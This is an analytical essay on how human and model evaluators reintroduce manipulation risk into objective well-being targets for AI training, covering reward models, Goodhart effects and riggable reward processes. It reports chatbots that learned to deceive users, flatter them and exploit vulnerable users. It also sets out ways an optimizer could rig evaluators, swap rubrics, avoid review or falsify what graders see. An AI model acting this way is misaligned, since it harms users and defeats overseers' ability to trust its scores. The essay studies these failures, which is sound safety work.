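# How human evaluators make objective targets for AI open to manipulation again

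## Objective standards of benefit and why they were thought hard to manipulate

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can measure whether a person wants, likes or approves of the output. This is an attitude-based target, because someone's desires, approval or judgment determine its value. Alternatively, the score can measure whether the output benefits the user (the person the system should benefit), whatever the user thinks of it. This requires an objective standard of benefit, under which something can be good for a person whether or not that person wants or approves of it.

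The choice of standard seems to matter for manipulation. A chatbot scored on a smoker's approval can raise its score by telling him that smoking is fine, but the same reply would earn nothing if the score depended on the state of his lungs. In training, however, experts, paid annotators or models of their judgments supply the score, so it may still depend on someone's attitudes. Whether manipulation also returns depends on how training works and, before that, on what "objective" means.

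### Whose attitudes a person's good depends on

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good *for* a person, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. Sobel (1997), in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, quotes L. W. Sumner's 1995 definition, by which a theory of well-being is subjective if it treats "my having a favorable attitude toward something as a necessary condition" of its benefiting me. An objective theory does not require this attitude, so a thing can benefit people who do not regard it favorably.

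According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, theories of well-being are standardly divided into three families. On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and many versions require that she be well informed. In a case John Rawls made famous, a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. An informed-desire theorist has to accept that counting grass is the best life for her. On a hedonist theory, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain; for Jeremy Bentham, a pleasure counts for more the longer and more intense it is. On an objective list theory, well-being consists of several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, so a recluse who doesn't want friends is missing something even if he disagrees.

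Desire theories are subjective and list theories are objective, but *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values* (Raibley) explains that hedonism is harder to place. The difficulty goes back to two accounts of pleasure that *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (Sumner 1992) finds among the classical utilitarians. Bentham thought pleasure was a feeling with its own pleasant tone, and such a feeling could be good for someone who does not want it. Henry Sidgwick could find nothing common to all pleasures except that we apprehend them as desirable, so on his account pleasure depends partly on the person's attitude.

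How we classify hedonism matters less for manipulation than it seems. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives its occupant the convincing illusion of, say, writing a great novel. A system that maximized its user's pleasure would fully meet its standard by running such a machine. To resist manipulation, a standard has to reward something outside the user's mind.

Even then, the protection may be partial. Sobel points out that a sensible objectivist will let preferences settle some matters, such as which flavor of ice cream is best for someone, while holding that other things, such as living in a seriously unequal relationship, are bad for a person whatever they prefer. If so, persuasion can still change what is good for a user in matters of taste, but not the value of goods like health, which does not depend on the user's opinion.

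### Gabriel's list of possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies this distinction to AI alignment, the task of ensuring that powerful AI systems act according to human values. He separates six possible meanings of "aligned".

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
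| Expressed intentions | What the user means | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behavior shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Full information is compatible with self-destructive ends |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for the user, objectively speaking | Stealing may be in my interest and still be wrong |
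| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone must choose the values |

Only the well-being target uses an objective standard of benefit in the sense above. Gabriel's account of well-being includes goods such as physical health, nutrition, shelter, education, social relationships and autonomy. He thinks the target's main advantages are that a system with this aim would not assist in self-harm and would be less likely to harm other people. However, he prefers the values target because interests alone do not settle conflicts between people.

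Gabriel does not include resistance to manipulation among his reasons, but one of his objections to revealed preferences, that they adapt, suggests it. Amartya Sen observed that people who have lived with deprivation may come to want less. A system that serves their preferences will then serve them badly. Gabriel treats this as a distortion already present in the data, but a system that talks to its user all day could also produce it.

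Let *w* stand for the facts of the user's life after an interaction (health, money, whether the flight is really booked) and *a* for the user's attitudes. An attitude-based score has the form S(*w*, *a*). The system can raise S by improving *w*, as intended, or by changing *a* and leaving *w* alone. Changing *a* is often easier, and the two can't be told apart from the score alone.

Informed preferences are a middle case. An AI should not benefit from planting a false belief in the user, since the informed version of the user would not hold it, but a planted desire might well remain after the user's false beliefs were corrected.

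### How preferences become a training signal

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. To make it useful, developers commonly show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. These pairwise comparisons train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number r(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

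P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(*x*, A) − r(*x*, B)]))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. The reward model predicts annotators' choices, and the formula has no term for benefit.

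Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy (the model under training, seen as a rule for producing outputs) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes the average of

r(*x*, *y*) − β · log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that developers now add other training material, including synthetic data that they generate from written specifications. Human feedback still plays a central part, and most of it records what people prefer in the short term.

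Companies can also skip the annotators and use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free, which makes the user's approval itself the score.

### Training on the user's approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on user ratings. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and built four settings from about 128,000 opening situations. Users discussed a personal problem such as drinking, tried to book something through a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised a political question. Language models played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per setting, treated the ten best-rated as thumbs-up and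 the ten worst as thumbs-down, and updated the chatbot on those. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drinking and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and agreed with political views, however extreme. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded. When users were considering trying something harmful, it left out the bad consequences, and many more of them went ahead.

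In these runs every user rewarded bad behavior, which is a strong assumption. The researchers therefore returned to the personal-problem setting and made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their habits, while treating everyone else properly. Its average behavior therefore looked fine, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) and toxicity did not change.

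Safeguards helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The researchers acknowledge that the users were simulated and some of the settings were contrived. They wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, and did not try to estimate how often it does. They call the result feedback *gaming* because the chatbot mostly exploited what users would already reward. It changed what simulated users believed about a booking and what they decided to do, but the experiment does not show it going further and changing users' lasting values.

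### What later evidence adds

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that Willison (2025) highlights, the company said it believed the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI released several changes at once, the effect of the ratings cannot be isolated.

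Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the potential for such harm was moderate or severe. Approval was also above average among users who seemed to have already adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average among those who seemed to have acted on the chatbot's words or judgments against their own values, and who often said they regretted it. This illustrates the weakness of an attitude-based target, since people who do not know they have been misled have no reason to mark the answer down.

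The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Severe cases are also rare. The most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. And a reward model can be a better target than raw approval. When the researchers used an Anthropic reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, the share of such answers changed little.

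The most direct follow-up to the 2024 experiment complicates its claim that harmful behavior emerges reliably. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chatbots of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the experiment's settings, with half the simulated users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each chatbot treated gameable users than the rest. In the therapy setting, larger models tended to be less harmful by this measure (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, on a scale from −1 to 1). Larger models tended to be more harmful in the setting where a general-purpose chatbot gives advice on first-time risks (+0.81) and in the one with political questions (+0.72).

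Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and harm there. The simulated users' ratings could also reward good behavior, since a reply could gain points by asking the user a question. The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, so training could reinforce only what the model already tended to write, whereas the earlier method selected extremes from a large pool. Rewarding approval therefore makes exploitation possible but not inevitable. However, the users were again simulated, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems.

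### What an objective target changes

One of the simulated users in the 2024 experiment is a 49-year-old IT manager who has smoked for more than 25 years. He has just learned that he has high blood pressure and asks whether it is too late to quit. Suppose the chatbot replies that the damage is done and that cigarettes keep him sharp at work. He is relieved and clicks thumbs-up, so S(*w*, *a*) rises.

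An objective target has the form B(*w*), which does not depend on *a*. If two replies leave the facts of his life the same, they get the same score, however differently he feels about them. Convincing him that he has had excellent advice therefore does not raise the score. This is the apparent advantage of objective standards, and the reasoning is sound as far as it goes.

The target removes the reward for changing his opinion when nothing else changes, but it still rewards deceiving him for his own good, because what he does next is part of *w*. A chatbot that scares him into quitting with invented statistics improves his health and raises B. Such well-meant deception is plausible. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. An objective list theorist can respond by putting autonomy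 on the list, so that deceiving him counts as a loss even when his blood pressure improves.

Measuring B directly would mean waiting twenty years for the smoker's medical records, which is too long for a training run. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, often written by experts, against which a grader scores each answer. The grader is usually another language model. For the smoker's question, doctors might award 5 points for explaining that quitting still lowers his risk and 3 for suggesting that he ask his doctor about treatment, and deduct 6 for endorsing smoking. The grader decides which criteria an answer meets, adds up the points and divides by the 8 available. An answer that explains the benefit of quitting but never mentions a doctor scores 5/8, or about 0.63. The reassuring answer scores below zero. The smoker's reaction does not affect the score, although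 the doctors' choice of criteria and the grader's reading of the answer both do.

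## How an objective standard becomes an evaluator's verdict

Suppose a company wants an assistant that improves its users' health. Whether their health improves is an objective standard, but to score each answer by it, the company has to define health, find physicians to write rubrics, choose a grader to mark answers against them, and turn the marks into a reward. Each step relies on somebody's judgment and loses part of what the standard meant.

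### From health to a reward

The company's own staff make the first judgment when they decide what counts as health and how to weigh it against other goods. Anything their definition omits has no effect on later scores. They must decide, for example, whether the smoker is better off if he gives up the cigarette breaks where he sees his only friends at work. Philosophical theory will not settle such cases. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth family of theories to the usual three, perfectionism, on which people flourish by developing virtues and exercising their capacities. It recommends drawing on all four, but the staff must still decide what to do when the theories conflict.

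Companies that run recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos each user sees, also turned to human judgment after simpler measures failed. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe a common pattern in which a company names a problem such as clickbait, collects labeled examples, trains a model on the labels and adjusts its recommendations accordingly. Companies had first tried measures such as how long readers stayed on a page, but these could not capture even a concept as uncontroversial as clickbait. Stray and colleagues warn that this approach favors the problems designers happen to notice, and the designers' own moral views.

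Physicians make the next set of judgments when they write the rubrics. A large-scale example is HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries helped build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation has its own rubric, which may list facts to include or, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), technical jargon to avoid. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, according to Borgohain and Mariathas's *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the rubrics to Google's AI search summaries, the median summary was graded on 12 criteria,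 and about 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid.

HealthBench rates answers on communication quality, instruction-following, accuracy, contextual understanding and completeness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. None of these categories measures the patient's health afterwards, and one that did would be hard to add because the conversations are simulated and there is generally no patient to follow up. The rubrics therefore reflect what physicians *expect* to help. If physicians share a mistaken belief about a treatment, an answer that repeats the mistake can earn full marks.

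The third judge is the grader, which in HealthBench is OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. It checks one criterion at a time. Using a model makes grading cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but what a physician intended a criterion to test affects the grade only as far as the wording conveys it.

HealthBench then adds up the points. It is a test, but a developer can use the same total as a training reward. The smoker's answer gets a reward of 5/8, calculated from point values that someone chose, whether ten physicians would all have given it that score or would have been evenly divided.

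### How far physicians agree

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 verdicts from HealthBench's check on its own grading, in which 186 physicians judged whether a model's answer met one of 34 criteria that many conversations share. Nearly every case (one answer and one criterion) had exactly two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people marking "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. OpenAI's figures for agreement between physicians range from 55% to 75%, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

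Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the choice of criterion 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or on chance, which can't be separated because no physician judged the same case twice. Missing information mattered somewhat. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out context, but on only 13.4% of those in which the only uncertainty was medical, about the same as where there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Even so, this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

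The wording of the shared criteria also leaves room for value judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify these criteria as factual, procedural or normative, and about 70% were classified as normative by majority vote. However, the models did not agree closely on what "normative" covers, and the criteria for single conversations, which are far more numerous, may be more factual.

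Narrow criteria seem to produce more consistent verdicts. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), rankings on case-specific checklists agreed moderately to strongly across repeated consultations (0.545 to 0.915, where 1 means the same order). Ratings of whether the speaker explained things clearly or addressed the patient's concerns had poor reliability. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. The physicians who judged the conversations agreed that most were good but could not reliably rank them. Ranking matters for training, which depends on which answers score higher.

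Small disagreements between graders can add up. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded 78 cases, and their total scores for a case differed by an average of 0.235 out of 1. With that gap, the smoker's answer that scored 0.63 with one physician might score 0.39 with another. When *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, tried GPT-5.1 as a stricter grader, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every model, and some models changed places in the ranking.

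Agreement figures reveal only errors that evaluators do not share. If every physician overrates confident answers, they will still agree with each other, and a grader that imitates them will pass validation.

### Well-being by questionnaire

Blood tests can measure some aspects of health, but training an assistant for well-being more broadly requires other measures. Recent proposals rely partly on asking the user.

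In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer an optional mode optimized for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. They want to contact consenting users days or weeks after a conversation, at first to evaluate the assistant and later, if the measures prove valid, to train it. For studies, they suggest instruments such as the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, both questionnaires about one's own life. On the second, for example, people rate how far they agree that their life is close to their ideal. They would also prefer conversations that leave users with less regret or greater clarity, which again are mostly things that users report.

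They propose the two questionnaires for comparing assistants in studies, not for scoring single replies, so an optimizer would not be directly rewarded for raising the answers. If follow-up reports did become a training signal, the score would again depend on the user's attitudes, though measured later. The delay should help, because people often see the consequences of bad advice within weeks. But it does not solve the adaptation problem that Gabriel took from Sen. An assistant that gradually persuaded a lonely user to expect less from friendship might raise her life satisfaction without improving her life.

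Signals that are easier to collect depend on other judges. Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective, or training a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. Someone has to decide whether each reply has those features or label the outcomes the model learns from.

Laukkonen and colleagues want long-term studies that combine self-reports with observation. Some of their measures, such as mood, loneliness and emotional satisfaction, mostly concern how people feel. Others depend less on feelings, such as whether a user who completed a task with help can later do it alone. A researcher can test that without asking for the user's opinion. In public statistics on well-being, Stray and colleagues similarly distinguish reports of subjective states ("I am tired"), reports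 of objective states ("I went to work today") and figures such as the unemployment rate. Whether someone went to work is an objective fact, but the researcher still relies on the person to report it.

### Do verdicts track benefit or create it?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious exactly when the gods love it. But Socrates thinks the gods love the act because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks their love makes it pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright generalized this "Euthyphro contrast". Suppose that, in good conditions, a thing has some quality exactly when a competent judge says it does. The judge's verdicts may *track* a quality that things have anyway, or they may *determine* which things have it.

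Wright thinks that our verdicts determine an object's color but only track its shape. Roughly, what makes an object red is that attentive people with normal sight judge it red in good light. But we can check whether an object is square by measuring its sides and angles, and the measurements settle the question even if it looks otherwise. We learn from experience that careful observers' judgments usually match the measurements, and they might not have.

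The corresponding claim about the assistant is that an answer benefits the user exactly when good physicians, judging in good conditions, say that it does. For health, this resembles the case of shape. Patients can get worse after following advice that every good physician endorsed, so the verdicts can at best track the benefit. Well-being as a whole is harder to classify because we can't measure friendship the way we measure shape. But Wright's discussion of morality suggests a problem for the view that verdicts create well-being. We have to assume some moral truths to say who is fit to judge whether a remark was culpably insensitive. Similarly, a company that selects people to judge what is good for users already relies on some view of what is good for them.

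A designer who hires physicians therefore intends their verdicts to track the benefit. But training rewards the optimizer as if the verdicts created the benefit, because benefit influences the reward only through the verdict. Two answers with the same verdict earn the same reward even if they would affect the smoker very differently, and a helpful answer that gets a poor verdict becomes less likely.

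An ordinary training score lacks two safeguards that Wright's account of color has. Wright's account excludes judgments made in the dark, and it ties color to observers as they actually are, so tomatoes could still be red if everyone went color-blind tomorrow. A training score counts a tired annotator's verdict like any other, and if evaluators come to accept worse answers, those answers score higher.

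A system trained on evaluators' verdicts will not necessarily aim at those verdicts. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue, one participant expects that a system strongly optimized on human ratings will aim at the rating process itself. The other replies that training reinforces a mixture of looking good and being good, so the system may partly learn the intended aim. The dialogue offers no experiment to settle the question. The more modest claim about reward holds either way, because training equally rewards a system that cares about the smoker and one that cares about its score, as long as their answers receive equal verdicts.

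*Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) recounts an objection to Wright that helps show what optimization changes. The philosopher Mark Johnston pointed out that "John believes it is red because it is red" is a genuine causal explanation, which is hard to understand if being red consists in such beliefs. "The physician approved the answer because it would help" is also a genuine explanation, and before training it may often be the right one. After training has searched through thousands of answers for those that win approval, any given approval has a second explanation, which is that the search selected the answer for winning approval.

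### What selection does to errors

A simple model separates the two explanations. Let B be the benefit of an answer, V the evaluator's verdict on it, and E the evaluator's error:

V = B + E

So far this is only bookkeeping, because E is whatever makes the sum come out right. Now suppose that, across the answers the policy might write, B and E are independent, both follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and B has a variance of 1. The variance of V is then 1 + Var(E), of which benefit contributes 1. Among answers with a given verdict, expected benefit is the verdict multiplied by benefit's share of the variance:

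E[B | V] = V / (1 + Var(E))

Here E[ ] denotes an average, and E alone is the error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives a more general version. When Var(E) = 1, an answer with a verdict of 2 has an expected benefit of 1. When Var(E) = 3, its expected benefit is only 0.5, and the other 1.5 points are error. The evaluator in this model is unbiased because the errors average zero over all answers, but the average error is positive among answers with high verdicts. Uniform leniency would do no harm, because it would raise every verdict equally and leave the order of the answers unchanged.

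Choosing the best of many answers makes the effect larger. If a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest verdict, the model predicts the following averages:

| Variance of the error | Verdict on the chosen answer | Its benefit | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |

The least reliable evaluator produces the highest score and the smallest benefit, so high scores alone are weak evidence of success. The Decoder reports that answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' own answers on HealthBench in 2025. Those scores don't show whether the models' answers were better for patients or better at covering the points on a list.

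Averaging several evaluators' verdicts reduces the errors they make independently. Suppose Var(E) = 3 for one physician, of which 2 comes from personal error and 1 from beliefs that all physicians share. A panel of ten reduces the personal part to 0.2 and leaves the shared part at 1. At a verdict of 2, expected benefit rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, and no panel, however large, could raise it above 1.

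In this model, a higher verdict always means a higher expected benefit, so error can make optimization disappointing but never harmful. But in practice, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that as training pushed answers toward higher scores from a reward model, their quality, as measured by a second, "gold" reward model, first rose and then fell. Independent normal errors cannot produce that fall. The experiments leave out the errors most relevant here, because the gold model stood in for the evaluators' true labels and nobody compared those labels with what people actually wanted.

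The model can fail in two important ways. First, large errors may be much more common than the normal distribution allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It proves that if error is independent of benefit, and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme benefits (a heavier tail), then expected benefit falls back to its ordinary average as the required verdict rises without limit. This happens because the highest verdicts then come mostly from extreme errors.

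Second, errors may depend on benefit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If B and E are still normal but have a covariance *c*, the formula becomes

E[B | V] = V · (1 + *c*) / (1 + Var(E) + 2*c*)

As long as benefit varies more than error, the multiplier stays positive and optimization still helps. If Var(E) = 3 and *c* = −1.2 (a correlation of about −0.7), however, the multiplier is −0.125, so an answer with a verdict of 2 has an expected benefit of −0.25, which is worse than average. A negative covariance means that evaluators tend to overrate the most harmful answers. There is no obvious reason for ordinary carelessness to produce this pattern, but there is one when a policy can make harmful answers look good, so it matters whether an optimizer can cause errors as well as select them.

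### Objections

A defender of objective standards can say that none of this makes well-being subjective. On Sumner's definition, well-being is subjective only if it depends on the attitudes of the person who benefits, and the physician is judging someone else's well-being. The smoker would be better off quitting even if every grader disagreed.

That is correct, but the argument is about the score, which training uses in place of the standard. The approval score S(*w*, *a*) depended on the facts of the user's life and on his attitudes. The rubric score V(*y*, *e*) depends on the text of the answer, *y*, and on the evaluators' beliefs and standards, *e*. The evaluators' attitudes have replaced the user's, and the facts of his life affect the score only as far as someone can predict them from the text. The exchange is still worth making, because a physician knows more about nicotine than a worried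 smoker does and has less reason to want to hear that smoking is harmless.

Another objection is that all measurement relies on instruments. We read temperatures from thermometers without concluding that temperature depends on thermometers or giving up on measuring it, so by this argument we should treat physicians the same way.

An optimizer with access to a heat source could make a thermometer give a false reading, but it couldn't change the reading by argument. A physician's verdict is supposed to respond to reasons, and the answer being assessed supplies many of them. A language model with fixed weights falls somewhere in between. No answer can permanently change its standards, but its verdict depends on how the answer is worded. We can also check a thermometer against other instruments. For a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly", the usual check on a physician is another physician,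 who may make the same mistake.

A third objection is that some outcomes need almost no judgment. Death records will show whether the smoker is alive in twenty years, and the assistant can't change them by being eloquent. For such outcomes, the analogy with thermometers largely holds, and much of the worry about persuasion disappears.

People still have to choose these outcomes and weigh them. A company that counted only years of life would reward advice to accept a painful treatment for two more months in a hospital bed, and a registry cannot record how much such a month is worth. Because training cannot wait until he dies, the company would probably check after six months whether he had quit. It could measure the carbon monoxide in his breath or take his word for it, which would bring back self-report. But choosing and weighing outcomes does not by itself give an optimizer much opportunity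 to manipulate people. If they settle the outcomes and weights before training begins, and never read the assistant's answers, the assistant has little chance to change their minds.

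## When an optimizer can influence the verdicts it is scored on

So far, the evaluators' beliefs and standards, *e* in the rubric score V(*y*, *e*), have stayed fixed while training searched for answers *y* that score well. If those answers can also change *e*, the optimizer is no longer limited to exploiting errors the evaluators already make, and can exploit new errors that it causes.

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the reward a system receives always matches the true reward, which rules out the system influencing its own scores. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*, and they expect it to fail in many important applications, especially where people supply the feedback. They built a simulated world without this assumption. The distance between two blocks represents the reward, and the system being trained can push the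 blocks. They also give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, so that the user becomes easier to please and gives higher ratings. An assistant might also make physicians and annotators easier to please, although an objective standard of benefit was supposed to prevent this kind of influence.

### Influenceable and riggable scoring processes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways in which a scoring process can resist influence. In the paper's setting, a system does not know at first which standard will determine its score, and it finds out as it goes along, for example by asking people. The symbol *μ* stands for the facts outside the system's control, including what each person would say if asked. The history *h* is the complete record of what the system did and observed, and a standard R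 is a rule that gives every history a score. A scoring process assigns each standard a probability P(R | *h*), given the history.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the facts determine how likely each standard is, and the history matters only as evidence about the facts:

P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | *μ*) · P(*μ* | *h*), summed over all possible *μ*

Under such a process, a system can investigate which standard is correct, but nothing it does can make a different one correct.

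A process is *unriggable* if it meets a weaker condition, which is that the system cannot change the standard it should expect on average. If M(*h*) = Σ P(R | *h*) · R is the average standard after history *h*, then

Σ P(*h* | π) · M(*h*), summed over all possible *h*,

must be the same for every policy π, and must remain so from any later point onward. If this fails, the process is riggable, and the system can push the expected standard toward one that is easier to satisfy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

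Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. They assume the banker's standard is easier to satisfy, so becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1. The classification depends on what the child knows before asking.

| What the child knows | Expected score from asking the mother | Expected score from asking the father | The process is |
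|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

When the parents agree, their shared opinion settles the child's career, and asking either one reveals it.

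When the parents answer independently, the child gains nothing on average by choosing which one to ask, but the choice can still decide the career. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The child could then end up in either career, depending on whom they ask. No rule that goes from facts to careers can give both results from the same facts, so the process is influenceable.

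When the child knows both answers in advance, choosing which parent to ask means choosing a career. Suppose a penalty of 1 is then added for asking the mother. Asking her is now worse by either standard, but the child still does it, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never incurs a guaranteed loss of this kind. For every riggable process, some relabeling of the standards makes the best policy incur one.

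The same reasoning applies to a health assistant that chooses which of two physicians will review its plan for the smoker. A physician may judge the plan by whether he understands his options, which is easy to satisfy and earns 10, or by whether he is likely to quit, which is harder and earns 1. If both physicians always apply the same standard, the assistant's choice is harmless. If their standards vary independently from case to case, the assistant can't gain by choosing, though the smoker's plan may depend on who happened to read it. Once the assistant can predict which physician is lenient, it gains by sending every plan to that one. An assistant that works with the same physicians for months may well learn to predict this, so a choice that was harmless at first may not stay harmless.

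The assistant might also gain by avoiding review. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a small simulated grid, where it could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. When both parents would certainly say doctor, the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, the process gave each career a probability of one half, so the agent earned 4.9 points by walking to the money. The trip was worth −0.1 by the doctor's standard, which was the correct one.

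Even an unriggable process can fail badly. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether a system plays chess as white or as black, and the system scores a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two scoring rules but not the sides. With or without the swap, the score has a 50% chance of rewarding a win for white, so the average standard does not change. But after the swap, the system earns its point when its opponent wins, so it can score by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

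Something similar could happen in medicine if half of an assistant's cases called for urgent referral and half for reassurance. If the assistant could swap the two rubrics, it would earn points for reassuring patients who needed urgent referral. An audit that only counted how often graders used each rubric would miss the swap, because each would still be used half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected scores, but the counterpart may use standards that nobody would choose. In the example of the parents who answer independently, one counterpart averages the banker's and doctor's scores when the parents would disagree. When both would say banker, it takes one and a half times the banker's score and subtracts half the doctor's.

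They warn that a process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for developers, who want evaluators to correct a bad rubric. If the system can affect what the evaluators notice or think, it can also affect the correction.

### How influence reaches the verdict

Causal diagrams help to locate the problem. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a system's actions, the state of the world and the reward as nodes, with an arrow wherever one node can directly affect another. On the intended path, the action changes the world and the change in the world earns the reward. When people train or update the reward function from feedback, the action may also affect that function, which opens another path:

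action → reward function in use → reward

Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for inappropriate influence over this training or updating. For the health assistant, the middle node is the evaluator's current standard. The incentive to tamper requires both the arrow from the assistant's answers to that standard and the arrow from the standard to the reward, since the assistant gains nothing from swaying an evaluator whose verdicts don't affect its reward. Training on verdicts needs the second arrow, so removing the incentive means removing the first.

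Another path leaves the standard alone and changes the evidence:

action → what the evaluator observes → reward

One hypothetical example is a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination, and then stops driving. A health assistant that misreported a smoker's test results to a physician would likewise be falsifying the information used to evaluate it. If it instead convinced the physician that stress matters more than smoking, it would be changing the standard used to evaluate it.

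A system can also tamper with its reward by avoiding someone. In a game that Everitt and colleagues describe, a system is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function initially favors rocks by mistake. Walking past a user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles changes it directly. The system can raise its score by going around the user or by using the tiles. The optimal policy for a standard reinforcement learner sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and then collects everything.

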